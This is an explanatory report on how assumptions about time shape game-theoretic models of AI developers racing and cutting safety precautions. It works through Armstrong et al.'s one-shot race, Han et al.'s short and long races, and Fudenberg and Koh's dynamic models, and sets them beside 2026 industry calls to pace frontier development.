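# Timescale assumptions in models of AI developers racing and cutting safety

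## Background: how race models work and where time enters them

A race model is a mathematical description of competitors who want to reach the same goal first and can move faster by taking more risk. In models of AI development, the competitors are companies or states, the goal is a system powerful enough to give its owner a large advantage, and the risk is a disaster, which becomes more likely when a developer skimps on safety precautions. Economists have modelled races for new technologies since the late 1970s. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) traces that literature and identifies as its own addition the assumption that research by any one firm exposes all firms to the same disaster.

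In many models of AI races, competition pushes precautions below the level the competitors would choose if they could decide together. This result depends partly on assumptions about time, such as how far away the prize is and how long the winner keeps it, and a modeller can make these assumptions without stating them. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), for example, each team chooses its precautions once, and then the race ends.

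### The parts of a race model

The players are the developers, and each chooses a level of safety investment, meaning the time, computing power or money it spends on lowering risk, which slows its progress. One rule sets what the first to finish receives and what is left for the others. Another sets how the chance of disaster depends on the developers' safety investments.

The last part is a method for predicting what the players will do. Most models look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could gain by changing only their own choice. An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good for any player. Models that unfold over time use a stricter test. Fudenberg and Koh, for example, require that neither firm could gain by changing course at any point the game might reach.

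A small example shows how an equilibrium can leave everyone worse off. Suppose developers A and B are equally close to finishing. The first to finish earns 100 and the second earns nothing. Precautions take three months, so a developer who skips them is certain to beat one who takes them. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. A system built with precautions is safe, but one built without them has a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster that leaves both developers with nothing. Each cell below gives A's average payoff, then B's.

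| | B takes precautions | B skips precautions |
|---|---|---|
| A takes precautions | 50, 50 | 0, 60 |
| A skips precautions | 60, 0 | 30, 30 |

If B is careful, A can expect to earn 50 by being careful too, or 60 by skipping precautions, since A is then certain to win but has only a 60 percent chance that nothing goes wrong. If B skips precautions, A earns nothing by being careful and can expect 30 by skipping them too. A does better by skipping precautions whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both skip them and each expects 30, although each would expect 50 if both were careful. Game theorists call this pattern of payoffs a prisoner's dilemma. A race to the bottom is an equilibrium in which each developer takes fewer precautions than all would prefer, because the others do.

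The result depends on the numbers. If the chance of disaster rises to 60 percent, skipping precautions against a careful rival earns only 40, less than the 50 from care. Mutual care is then an equilibrium, but so is mutual neglect, because a developer whose rival skips precautions gets 20 by skipping them too and nothing by taking them. The problem is now trust, since each developer would be careful if it could count on the other to be. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find the same two cases in a model of two firms that advance steadily until they stop for good. When the risk is low relative to the profit from further development, a firm wants to continue whatever its rival does, but when the risk is high, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops too.

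If the chance of disaster is again 40 percent but A has a twelve-month lead, A can spend three months on precautions, still finish first, and collect 100. Skipping the precautions would bring only 60 on average, so A has no reason to skip them, even though the prize and the danger are the same as before.

One simplification in the table deserves a warning. Speed there has no value except for beating the rival, whereas in practice a useful technology is worth more if it comes sooner. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, allow for this in a model where developers tend to copy whichever strategy has paid best. They reserve the name "dilemma zone" for cases in which the developers would all gain from safety and unsafe development spreads anyway. Where haste brings enough benefit at little enough risk, skipping precautions is what developers do and also what pays them best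 as a group, so there is no race to the bottom to prevent. (Their measure of welfare is the average payoff among the developers, so losses to people outside the race do not enter into it.)

### The argument in five premises

In words, the argument for a race to the bottom runs as follows.

1. Precautions cost time.
2. Arriving first pays much more than arriving second.
3. Rivals are close enough for the lost time to matter.
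4. Each developer bears only part of the harm that a disaster would do.
5. Nobody can respond to a rival's haste, or agree with the rival on restraint, before the race ends.

Therefore each developer takes fewer precautions than all of them would prefer.

The fourth premise is easy to overlook in the table, where a disaster is no worse for a developer than losing. If a disaster also did 1,000 in damage to everyone else, outsiders would face an expected loss of 400 when both developers skipped precautions, and neither developer would take that loss into account. A developer who had to bear the whole 1,000 would never skip precautions when its rival was careful.

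Every one of these premises contains a quantity measured in time, and for some values of that quantity the premise is false.

In the model of Han and colleagues, the number of rounds a developer loses by taking precautions depends on the number of steps to the prize. A careful developer needs W rounds of work to reach the prize and a careless one needs W/s, where s is the speed gained by cutting corners. If s is 1.5, a careless developer finishes a 100-round race in about 67 rounds and a six-round race in four. The proportion saved is the same, but the careless developer finishes about 33 rounds ahead in the longer race and only two ahead in the shorter one. A careful rival also has far more time to notice and react in the longer race.

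The second premise depends on the prize being permanent. A developer who arrives three months early wins only three months of extra profit if it must share the market once its rival catches up, but it wins all later profit too if it can lock the rival out for good. The table uses a winner-take-all payoff rule, which builds in permanence by giving the whole prize to the first developer to arrive and nothing to the rest.

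Closeness, in the third premise, depends on *lead duration*, which is how long a developer stays in first place, and the *speed of capability gains*, which determines how much a gap of a given number of months changes what systems can do. If two developers follow the same path three months apart and capability on some scale doubles every year, the follower has 84 percent of the leader's capability. If it doubles every month, the follower has an eighth. Spending those three months on precautions would be a tolerable delay for a developer in the first case, but might ruin it commercially in the second.

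How much of the harm a developer bears depends partly on the *time of harm*. A disaster during training hits the company running it. Damage that surfaces ten years later may fall on a company with different managers and shareholders, or on no company at all. Even a developer that will certainly bear the harm must look far enough ahead to care about it. In this report, a developer's *decision horizon* is how far ahead it weighs consequences.

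The horizon also matters for the fifth premise, because the threat of retaliation next year restrains only a developer that plans that far ahead. A rival also can't retaliate until it notices the cheating, and this detection lag determines how much the cheating developer can gain. If B notices within a week that A has dropped its precautions, and drops its own, A gains about a week on B instead of three months.

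### Hazard rates and discount rates

Models that run over time use one rate to express danger and another to compare present with future money.

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. At a constant hazard of 1 percent a month, the chance of avoiding disaster for a year is 0.99^12, or about 0.89, so the chance of disaster is roughly 11 percent. Over ten years, the chance of disaster is 70 percent. In continuous time, the probability of surviving to time t at a constant hazard λ is e^(−λt). If the hazard changes over time, the total hazard accumulated up to t replaces λt in this formula.

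A discount rate is the rate at which a developer values later profits and losses less than present ones. At a discount rate r, an amount due after t years is worth e^(−rt) of its face value today, so at 10 percent a year, 100 due in ten years is worth about 37 now. Discounting can bring back a dilemma that seemed to be solved. Suppose that in the table a disaster also costs each developer an additional 50. If that amount is due at once, skipping precautions against a careful rival is worth 60 − 0.4 × 50 = 40, and care is better. If it is due after ten years, it is worth only about 18 today, so skipping is worth about 53 and is again more profitable than care.

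Fudenberg and Koh weight each firm's future profit by both a discount factor and the probability that no disaster has happened by then, so the discount rate and the hazard rate add together. With a discount rate of 10 percent a year and a hazard of 1 percent a month, a profit ten years away counts for about 11 percent of its face value. The hazard that developers create therefore makes them put less weight on future profit. Whether this makes them more careful depends on whether their own restraint would lower the hazard.

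That in turn depends on where the hazard comes from. A state hazard is the risk from having a system of a given capability for a period of time. If thieves have a 1 percent chance each month of stealing a dangerous model, a developer who stops all research but keeps the model for a year still faces an 11 percent risk of theft. A step hazard is the risk from each advance to a more capable system. If each advance carries a 1 percent chance of disaster, twelve advances carry a total risk of about 11 percent, whether they take a year or a decade. A developer who stops after six advances has faced a total risk of about 6 percent and faces no further step hazard.

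Fudenberg and Koh have modelled both kinds of risk. In *Racing to Ruin*, the hazard comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so stopping removes all further risk while the firms keep earning from what they have built. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* uses state risk, a term it credits to Trammell and Aschenbrenner, and adds a safety threshold that rises at a fixed rate as safety research and institutions improve. The hazard exists only while the most capable system is above that threshold, so a pause works by letting safety catch up. If the leading firm is six months of full-speed work above the threshold, and safety advances half as fast as a racing firm, the pause must last twelve months, and the hazard continues throughout. Fudenberg and Koh call advancing at full speed "racing" and advancing no faster than safety knowledge allows "pacing".

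### The calls for pacing in 2026

The word had entered public debate shortly before. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would back a pause if every company and country joined in. He answered "I think so," according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, also said in Davos that he would like a slower schedule, but he ruled out slowing alone. He said that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology "at a similar pace" and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach, according to Infinity Compliance's *AGI timelines, AI chips, and a race no one can stop*. His two reasons closely match the wording of the third and fifth premises.

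In July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace automated AI development. The signatories wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on its own. The headline of an Axios article, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), made the comparison with game theory, and the article reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, considered pacing to be in everyone's interest.

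In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. He committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators at once, but said that common limits on speed would take coordination across the industry and eventually between governments. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*, Altman and Elon Musk supported him within days, and Hassabis agreed with the direction but said the details needed work. The article also noted that antitrust enforcers might not permit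 rivals to coordinate their pace. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable and proposed speed limits set by law. He called the race to the bottom "very real", though he also thinks a company can draw its rivals into competing on safety.

These statements don't prove that the models are right, since an executive who says that rivalry prevents restraint is also explaining why his own company has not stopped. Still, the people in the race now defend their conduct with the argument that race models formalise, and they disagree about the quantities in it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remark that if China pulled ahead on AI "then nothing else matters". This is the strongest form of the second premise, in which nobody can win back the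 prize. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes Amodei's argument that slowing self-improving AI from extremely fast to somewhat fast would give up "relatively little strategic advantage". Whether he is right depends on how long a lead lasts and how much AI capabilities advance in a few months.

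## A one-shot race and the time assumptions it leaves unstated

Neither of those quantities appears in *Racing to the Precipice*, the 2013 model on which several later ones build. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) credit it in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* as the first formal model of the race to the bottom in AI development. The model is simple enough to solve by hand, and the solution shows where assumptions about time enter.

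### Capability, safety and enmity

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and an upper limit μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. Here e is *enmity*, the share of value a team loses if a rival succeeds first. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave aside values above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

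A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so the two share a unit. Dropping all precautions raises a team's score as much as one extra unit of capability would. If μ is 0.5, the largest possible capability gap between two teams is worth half that much. As μ approaches 0, the teams become equally capable, the race depends only on how much safety each team gives up, and in equilibrium no team takes any precautions.

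The unit can also be read as time. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the model to firms, treats capability as how quickly a firm could develop the technology if it took no precautions. If total safety takes twelve months, one unit is twelve months and a capability margin of 0.25 is a three-month lead.

### How much safety the teams choose

The answer depends on what the teams know when they choose. Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. In this case, all teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

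Now let one team lower its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth (1 − e)s, a difference of es, so the team gains εes/μ. On the other side, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its system is now less safe by ε, which costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, which gives

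s = μ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller.

More rivals and more enmity reduce safety, and a larger role for ability increases it.

If each team knows its own capability x but not the others', the same comparison gives s = x/(en − e + 1), again with a maximum of 1. Able teams can afford more care, while a weak team has little hope of winning without cutting corners. The most capable team always wins, so the chance of disaster is the average of 1 − s over the possible capabilities of the best team. When μ is below en − e + 1, it comes to

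1 − nμ / [(n + 1)(en − e + 1)].

If every team knows every capability, only the top two matter. Call the margin between them Δ. When the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing less than s − Δ, so it can expect at most s − Δ from winning. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. Overtaking does not pay as long as s − Δ is no greater than (1 − e)s, which means as long as s is no greater than Δ/e. The leader takes as many precautions as it can without making an attack worthwhile:

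s = Δ/e, or 1 if that is smaller.

With the same three-month lead (Δ = 0.25), the leader chooses a safety of 0.25 at e = 1. It spends all three months of its lead on precautions and still faces a 75 percent chance of disaster. At e = 0.5, it can spend six months, twice its lead, and reach a safety of 0.5. The rival could win only with a system less than 25 percent safe, which would give it an expected payoff below 0.25. It can expect 0.25 by letting the safer leader finish, so it has no reason to cut safety to win.

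### Two teams with full enmity

If two teams know nothing, with e = 1 and μ = 0.5, each chooses a safety of 0.5/2 = 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 0.75. Each team expects a payoff of 0.125, compared with 0.5 if both chose total safety.

Where each team knows only its own capability, it chooses x/2. The better of two random capabilities between 0 and 0.5 has the probability density 8x, so the chance of disaster is

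∫₀^0.5 (1 − x/2) · 8x dx = 1 − 1/6 ≈ 0.83.

Where all capabilities are public, the margin has the density 8(0.5 − Δ), and the leader's safety is Δ. The chance of disaster is

∫₀^0.5 (1 − Δ) · 8(0.5 − Δ) dΔ = 5/6 ≈ 0.83.

The two results agree because both formulas reduce to 1 − μ/(n + 1) when e is 1 and μ is at most 1. They differ elsewhere, as the chances of disaster below show.

| Teams | e | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
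|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

In every row, disaster is least likely when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. The last two rows show a less familiar effect of adding teams. When teams know only their own capability, disasters come from weak winners, which are less likely with five teams because all five would have to be weak. When teams know everyone's capability, disasters come from close finishes, which become more common as teams are added.

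### The unstated assumptions about time

None of these quantities has to be a length of time. The equations contain no process of adjustment, although Armstrong and colleagues describe the equilibrium as the end of one, in which each team gradually cuts its precautions as the others do the same. If teams could watch each other and adjust, they could also answer a rival's added precautions with more of their own.

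Each team in the model decides only once, which is why Fudenberg and Koh call it a static game. Allowing repeated decisions could raise or lower safety, because a team that has pulled ahead can restore its precautions and a team just behind can drop them. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game with repeated decisions, taken from Domingos and Han. In every round, each of two companies chooses a safe step, worth 1 unit of progress, or an unsafe one, worth 1.5. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Each unsafe step adds to the company's own risk of losing everything, and a company that starts with unsafe steps can switch to safe ones later.

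The one-shot race also has a single finish line, and nobody earns anything before reaching it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms instead earn profit continuously, at a rate that depends on how capable each firm's technology is at that moment. A firm that falls behind for a while then loses only part of its income, while a disaster ends that income permanently. Both effects should raise safety. But a race with no finish line need not end, and when the risk is low enough, the firms in their model race forever.

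The 2013 model also assumes that the smallest difference in score decides the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add an element of chance. In their model, a state whose score is higher by d wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−md)), where e is now the base of natural logarithms and m measures how decisive a small advantage is. If m is 5, a margin of 0.1 wins 62 percent of the time. If m is 50, it wins 99 percent of the time. Less decisive races are usually safer, since cutting safety does less to improve the chance of winning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also find that making capabilities public is riskier than keeping them private only when the race is highly decisive. The 2013 model's warning about information therefore depends partly on its assumption that the smallest lead is enough to win.

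Capabilities in the 2013 model do not grow, so it omits two opposing effects of growth. Rapid improvement by rivals discourages precautions, because a developer loses more ground with each month of testing. But if developers learn how to make the technology safe as they go, they have more reason to wait. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) includes this learning. Its two states gain technical knowledge at random, and in each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) studies racing over a takeoff period, the time from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field.

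The teams also cannot respond to each other's actions. Letting them respond quickly should raise safety, because a developer could then slow down expecting its rival to follow. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms see at once when a rival stops. Both firms then stop no later than the point at which the risk of continuing outweighs the profit even for a firm whose rival has stopped. If firms learn of a stop slowly enough, racing for ever can be an equilibrium. This is consistent with the 2013 finding that information is dangerous, because the teams in that model learn about each other's abilities before making their only choice, whereas these firms learn about each other's actions in time to respond.

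In the one-shot race, any disaster comes at the moment of victory and only from the winner's system. Emery-Xu and co-authors also consider races in which the loser's precautions matter, and find that the danger grows with the loser's influence on safety, partly because each side can leave some of the safety work to the other. A long delay between victory and harm should also lower safety, because developers discount distant losses. But in both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, danger that builds up before anyone has won gives firms a reason to stop, because continuing to race puts their current profits at risk.

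Finally, in the model, a team that loses never catches up. If it could, losing would matter less, and every team would have less reason to hurry. But a follower who closes the gap before the finish also takes away the leader's room for precautions. Stafford and his co-authors model a weaker state that can catch up. They find that closing the gap raises the danger when enmity is moderate or the weaker state is too far behind to have a real chance. When enmity is high and the weaker state is fairly capable, catching up lowers the danger, because that state no longer has to gamble to win. They compare a state in this position to a runner who is behind but close enough to win by cheating.

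### What a longer lead does to safety

Both terms in the formula s = Δ/e involve a lead, though Armstrong and colleagues treat them as unrelated. The margin Δ is the lead that the top team can give up for safety. Enmity, e, is what a team loses by coming second, and part of that loss presumably depends on how far ahead the winner stays and for how long. The same technological conditions can therefore increase both Δ and e.

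Suppose again that total safety takes twelve months and that e is 0.5. A leader three months ahead chooses a safety of 0.5, and one six months ahead chooses total safety. But if a six-month lead would also let the winner shut its rivals out permanently, so that e rises to 1, the leader's safety falls back to 0.5, because the follower now has so much to lose that it will take nearly any risk to get in front. A longer lead makes the race safer only if the lead grows by a larger factor than the loss from coming second.

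The measured gap between two developers is not enough to predict how careful the leader will be. Two races with the same three-month gap can have very different equilibria if the follower in one will soon sell a similar product and the follower in the other will go out of business.

Roussel and his co-authors separate these two effects in a model of two states that can either pause, which is completely safe, or race, which carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. The harm from a catastrophe can exceed the value of a safe win. The temptation to cut corners is strongest when the states are nearly level, and both then race unless they fear catastrophe enough. Reducing the winner's advantage makes a joint pause easier to sustain.

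A wide gap also causes a problem in their model, because the leading state, confident of winning, may pause while the other sees a small chance to overtake it and races. In the 2013 model this gamble never succeeds, since the more capable team wins whenever all capabilities are public. If luck has some influence, a leader's decision to use its lead to take precautions can give the follower a reason to rush.

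### The number of firms

Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to merge, because fewer teams usually meant less danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines that idea with a model of firms racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays arrival. Fudenberg and Koh class this model as static too.

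When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to end in doom. Holding the total fixed makes this result easier to interpret than the corresponding 2013 result. In the 2013 model, each new team adds another random draw of capability, so a larger field is also likely to have a more capable winner.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the expected value of achieving AGI is negative, but the firms race anyway. Suppose that AGI earns its owner 100 if all goes well, that every firm loses 200 in the event of doom, and that the chance of doom is one half. The winner expects 50 − 100 = −50. A firm that stays out expects −100 once a rival succeeds, because it faces the same risk with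 no chance of the profit. Every firm would prefer that nobody build AGI, but each would rather build it than let another firm do so, as Dziuda explains in an account of the paper by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. She and her colleagues think this may help explain why some executives warn of catastrophe while investing billions in the technology.

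Giving each firm more resources, such as computing power, always brings AGI earlier, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. Below it, with few competitors, firms may spend some of the extra resources on safety and make the outcome safer. A limit on computing power could then delay AGI but make it more dangerous when it arrives. Whether the delay is worthwhile would depend on what safety researchers achieve in the meantime, and a game in which firms decide only once is poorly suited to that question.

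Among the other policies the paper considers, a firm's credible promise to go slowly would lead its competitors to slow down, and a cautious public project could have a similar effect. The promise has to be binding because firms in a one-shot game cannot wait to see whether a rival keeps it.

Not every static model implies that more competitors make things worse. Polborn (2025), one of the three co-authors, had earlier modeled players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger arises with two competitors, and further ones make everyone less reckless. The effect of a merger thus depends on what the extra firm would have added to the race. Removing a firm that would have drawn on a fixed pool of resources makes the race safer, whereas removing a third player from Polborn's contest makes the remaining two more reckless.

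## The number of steps to the prize: short races and long races

The distance to the prize cannot matter in a race with a single decision. Han and colleagues made this distance a parameter, W, the number of development rounds needed to reach what they call AI supremacy in some domain. They found that the same competitors, facing the same danger, can skip precautions when W is small and take them when W is large.

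### How the model works

Two developers compete, each working either safely or unsafely in each round. A safe developer moves at speed 1 and pays a cost c. An unsafe developer moves at a higher speed, s, and pays nothing. In every round the two share a benefit b, the revenue from products they can already sell, in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish W rounds' worth of work takes a prize B, and developers who finish together split it.

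A developer that works unsafely faces two risks. In each round of unsafe work, outsiders discover it with probability p_fo, and the developer then earns nothing for that round. A developer that works unsafely throughout the race also has a probability p_r of a disaster that wipes out everything it has gained, including the prize. Working unsafely half the time halves that probability.

The main calculations use c = 1, b = 4, s = 1.5 and B = 10,000. Leaving aside discovery, disaster and the prize, a developer then earns the following in each round.

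| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Developer works safely | 1 | 0.6 |
| Developer works unsafely | 2.4 | 2 |

For example, two safe developers each get half of 4, minus 1 for precautions. An unsafe developer facing a safe one gets 60 percent of the 4, because its speed is 1.5 out of a combined 2.5.

Developers follow one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe. A conditionally safe developer starts safely and then copies what its rival did in the previous round.

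In this evolutionary model, strategies spread by imitation. Each developer in a population of 100 earns an average payoff per round from its races. From time to time, a developer compares its payoff, f_A, with another's, f_B, and adopts the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))), where β sets how strongly the difference in payoffs affects imitation. Very occasionally, a developer picks a strategy at random. Han and colleagues calculate what share of time the population spends in each strategy.

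Developers need many races to learn by copying winners. If the race to the most powerful AI happens only once, it makes more sense to ask what a developer would choose after studying the payoffs.

### The short race

In this model, a race is short when the prize per round, B/W, is far larger than the shared revenue per round, b. With W = 100, the prize is worth 100 per round and the shared revenue only 4, so payoffs depend almost entirely on the prize.

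Two safe developers split the prize and get 50 per round each. Two unsafe developers also split it, but they finish in about 67 rounds, so each gets 75 per round if no disaster strikes. Universal safety therefore pays better when 50 is greater than 75(1 − p_r). In general terms, the condition is

p_r > 1 − 1/s,

which is 0.33 when s is 1.5.

Whether safety spreads is a separate matter. Suppose that half the population is always safe and half always unsafe. A safe developer gets 50 per round against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets 150 against a safe rival and 75 against an unsafe one, each multiplied by 1 − p_r. Safety does better on average when 50 is greater than 225(1 − p_r), or

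p_r > 1 − 1/(3s),

which is 0.78 when s is 1.5.

The two thresholds create three zones. In the compliance zone, where the risk of disaster is above 0.78, safe work spreads and gives developers the higher payoff. In the dilemma zone, between 0.33 and 0.78, unsafe work spreads even though safe work would give developers a higher payoff. In the innovation zone, below 0.33, unsafe work spreads and gives developers the higher payoff. Han and colleagues conclude that a short race needs regulation only in the dilemma zone. Enforcing safety in the innovation zone would reduce developers' payoffs.

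Neither threshold contains p_fo, because a developer whose neglect is discovered loses only a few units of revenue and can still win 10,000. Conditional safety doesn't help either. A conditionally safe developer falls behind in the first round, and although it then retaliates by matching its unsafe rival's speed, it finishes just behind and gets none of the prize.

Developers who reason about the payoffs would face much the same problem as those who imitate. Safe work wins no prize against an unsafe rival, so unsafe work is the better reply unless disaster is certain. Safe work is the better reply to a safe rival only if 50 exceeds 150(1 − p_r), which requires a risk above 0.67. The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma between 0.33 and 0.67, and a problem of trust above 0.67. For most of the dilemma zone, the conclusion does not depend on how developers learn.

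The innovation zone is less secure because it depends on measuring payoffs per round. That measure implies that a developer who finishes in a third less time can use the time saved just as profitably. If developers cared only about their total winnings from this one race, two unsafe developers would split the same 10,000 as two safe ones, so together they would gain nothing by rushing. The thresholds would fall to 0 and 0.67, the values the formulas give for s = 1, and the innovation zone would disappear.

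### The long race

A race is long when B/W is far smaller than b. With W = 1,000,000, the prize adds only 0.01 per round, and developers depend on their regular revenue. Unsafe work still earns more in each round if nothing goes wrong, as the table of payoffs shows. But a safe developer with an unsafe rival now earns 0.6 per round instead of almost nothing. A conditionally safe developer does better because it switches to unsafe work after one round, after which it earns 2 per round and limits its rival to 2 as well. Discovery also matters more, because it takes away the income that developers depend on.

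With the prize out of the picture, universal safety pays better than universal neglect when

p_r > 1 − (b − 2c) / [b(1 − p_fo²)],

and conditional safety spreads at the expense of unsafe work when p_r is above half that value. With no chance of discovery, the two thresholds are 0.50 and 0.25. If outsiders have an even chance of discovering neglect in each round, the thresholds fall to 0.33 and 0.17, and developers who are always safe also do better than unsafe ones, whatever the risk of disaster. If a discovered developer loses its revenue for a large part of the remaining race and not just for one round, the results are the same as if discovery were certain. In a short race, this harsher penalty changes nothing.

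The order of the thresholds has reversed. At a disaster risk of 0.4 with no chance of discovery, conditional safety spreads even though the developers would earn more if they all were unsafe. Han and colleagues therefore argue that policy should encourage risk-taking in this zone, for instance by monitoring developers less.

That advice depends on how much precautions cost. In the example, a safe developer spends half of its revenue on them, so if all developers skip them, each one's income doubles as long as no disaster happens. With no chance of discovery, the two thresholds simplify to 2c/b and c/b. If precautions cost 0.2 per round instead of 1, the range of risks in which developers are more careful than is good for them shrinks from 0.25–0.50 to 0.05–0.10. Counting harm to outsiders would further weaken the case for taking risks.

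The same payoffs give thresholds for races of intermediate length. The following figures again assume no chance of discovery.

| Rounds (W) | Universal safety pays best above a risk of | Conditional safety spreads above | Unconditional safety spreads above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.64 |

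Lengthening the race from 100 rounds to 1,000 narrows the dilemma zone only slightly. The zone disappears at a little over 9,000 rounds, when the revenue the two developers share during the race totals about 3.6 times the prize.

### What counts as long

That ratio is more informative than the number of rounds, because a round has no fixed length in the model. If each round took a day, a race of 1,000,000 rounds would last more than 2,700 years. A race can be long in the model's sense and still end within a few years if developers earn much more during it than they would gain by finishing first.

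Han and colleagues keep B at 10,000 while they vary W, which is a strong assumption because a more distant prize may also be larger. If a race of 1,000,000 rounds led to a prize of 100 million, the prize would again be worth 100 per round, and developers would behave as they do in the short race. Discounting would have the opposite effect, since it makes a distant prize worth less.

Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, gives AGI as an example of a technology that would probably take very long to reach, and self-driving cars safer than the average driver as one that would come sooner. But an AI able to do anything that people can do would presumably also be worth far more than a self-driving car, so being far off does not by itself make the race towards AGI a long one.

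The original model also fixes the number of rounds. Developers who knew that number and planned ahead would have a reason to skip precautions in the last round, when nobody can retaliate. This cannot happen in the model because its three strategies don't depend on how many rounds remain. In Han's later summary, each round has some probability of being the last, and W is the average number of rounds. Because developers don't know which round will be the last, the threat of retaliation remains throughout the race.

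Han and colleagues name two further limits. Unsafe work might lengthen the race by causing scandals that slow development or reduce trust in AI. AGI may also require solving several separate problems, each with its own race and timescale.

### Shared disasters and more competitors

In the basic model, a disaster ruins only the developer who caused it. Han and colleagues also consider disasters that destroy some or all of a safe rival's payoff. In a short race, this extension leaves both thresholds unchanged, because a safe developer with an unsafe rival has already lost the prize and has little other payoff at risk.

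In a long race, sharing the damage makes unsafe work more common. The unsafe developer's own risk is unchanged, but its safe rival is now worse off. Again assuming no chance of discovery, if a disaster destroys everything the rival has, conditional safety spreads only above a risk of 0.50 instead of 0.25. Han and colleagues count this as a gain in welfare because it removes the zone in which developers were more careful than their own interests required.

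This version of shared risk is narrow, however, because each developer still faces only its own disaster when both are unsafe. If either developer's disaster would instead ruin both, and the two risks were independent, two unsafe developers would keep their gains with probability (1 − p_r)². In a short race, universal safety would then give the highest payoff above a risk of 1 − 1/√s, or 0.18, instead of 0.33. Part of the innovation zone would therefore move into the dilemma zone.

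Adding competitors makes a short race more dangerous. With N developers, safety spreads only when

p_r > 1 − 1/(N·H_N·s),

where H_N is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. For s = 1.5, the threshold rises from 0.78 with two developers to 0.88 with three and 0.94 with five. The level above which universal safety pays best stays at 0.33, so the whole increase goes into the dilemma zone. The larger the group, the more likely it is to contain at least one developer who cuts corners, and one is enough to take the prize from all the others.

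In a long race, more competitors strengthen the case for risk-taking. With b = 6 and no chance of discovery, universal safety gives the highest payoff above a risk of 0.33 for two developers, but only above 0.83 for five. All five divide the same revenue, while each pays the full cost of precautions. A safe developer therefore spends 1 out of its share of 1.2 and keeps only 0.2. If the market grew along with the number of developers, this effect would disappear.

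### What regulators would need to know

Writing for a general audience, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022) concluded that regulators should find out how long each AI race is likely to last, and that the races expected to end soonest most need regulating. They warned against applying the same rule to every race. But a regulator would also have to know the disaster risk and the gain in speed to tell whether a race was in the dilemma zone, and Han acknowledges that such data are usually missing early in a technology's development.

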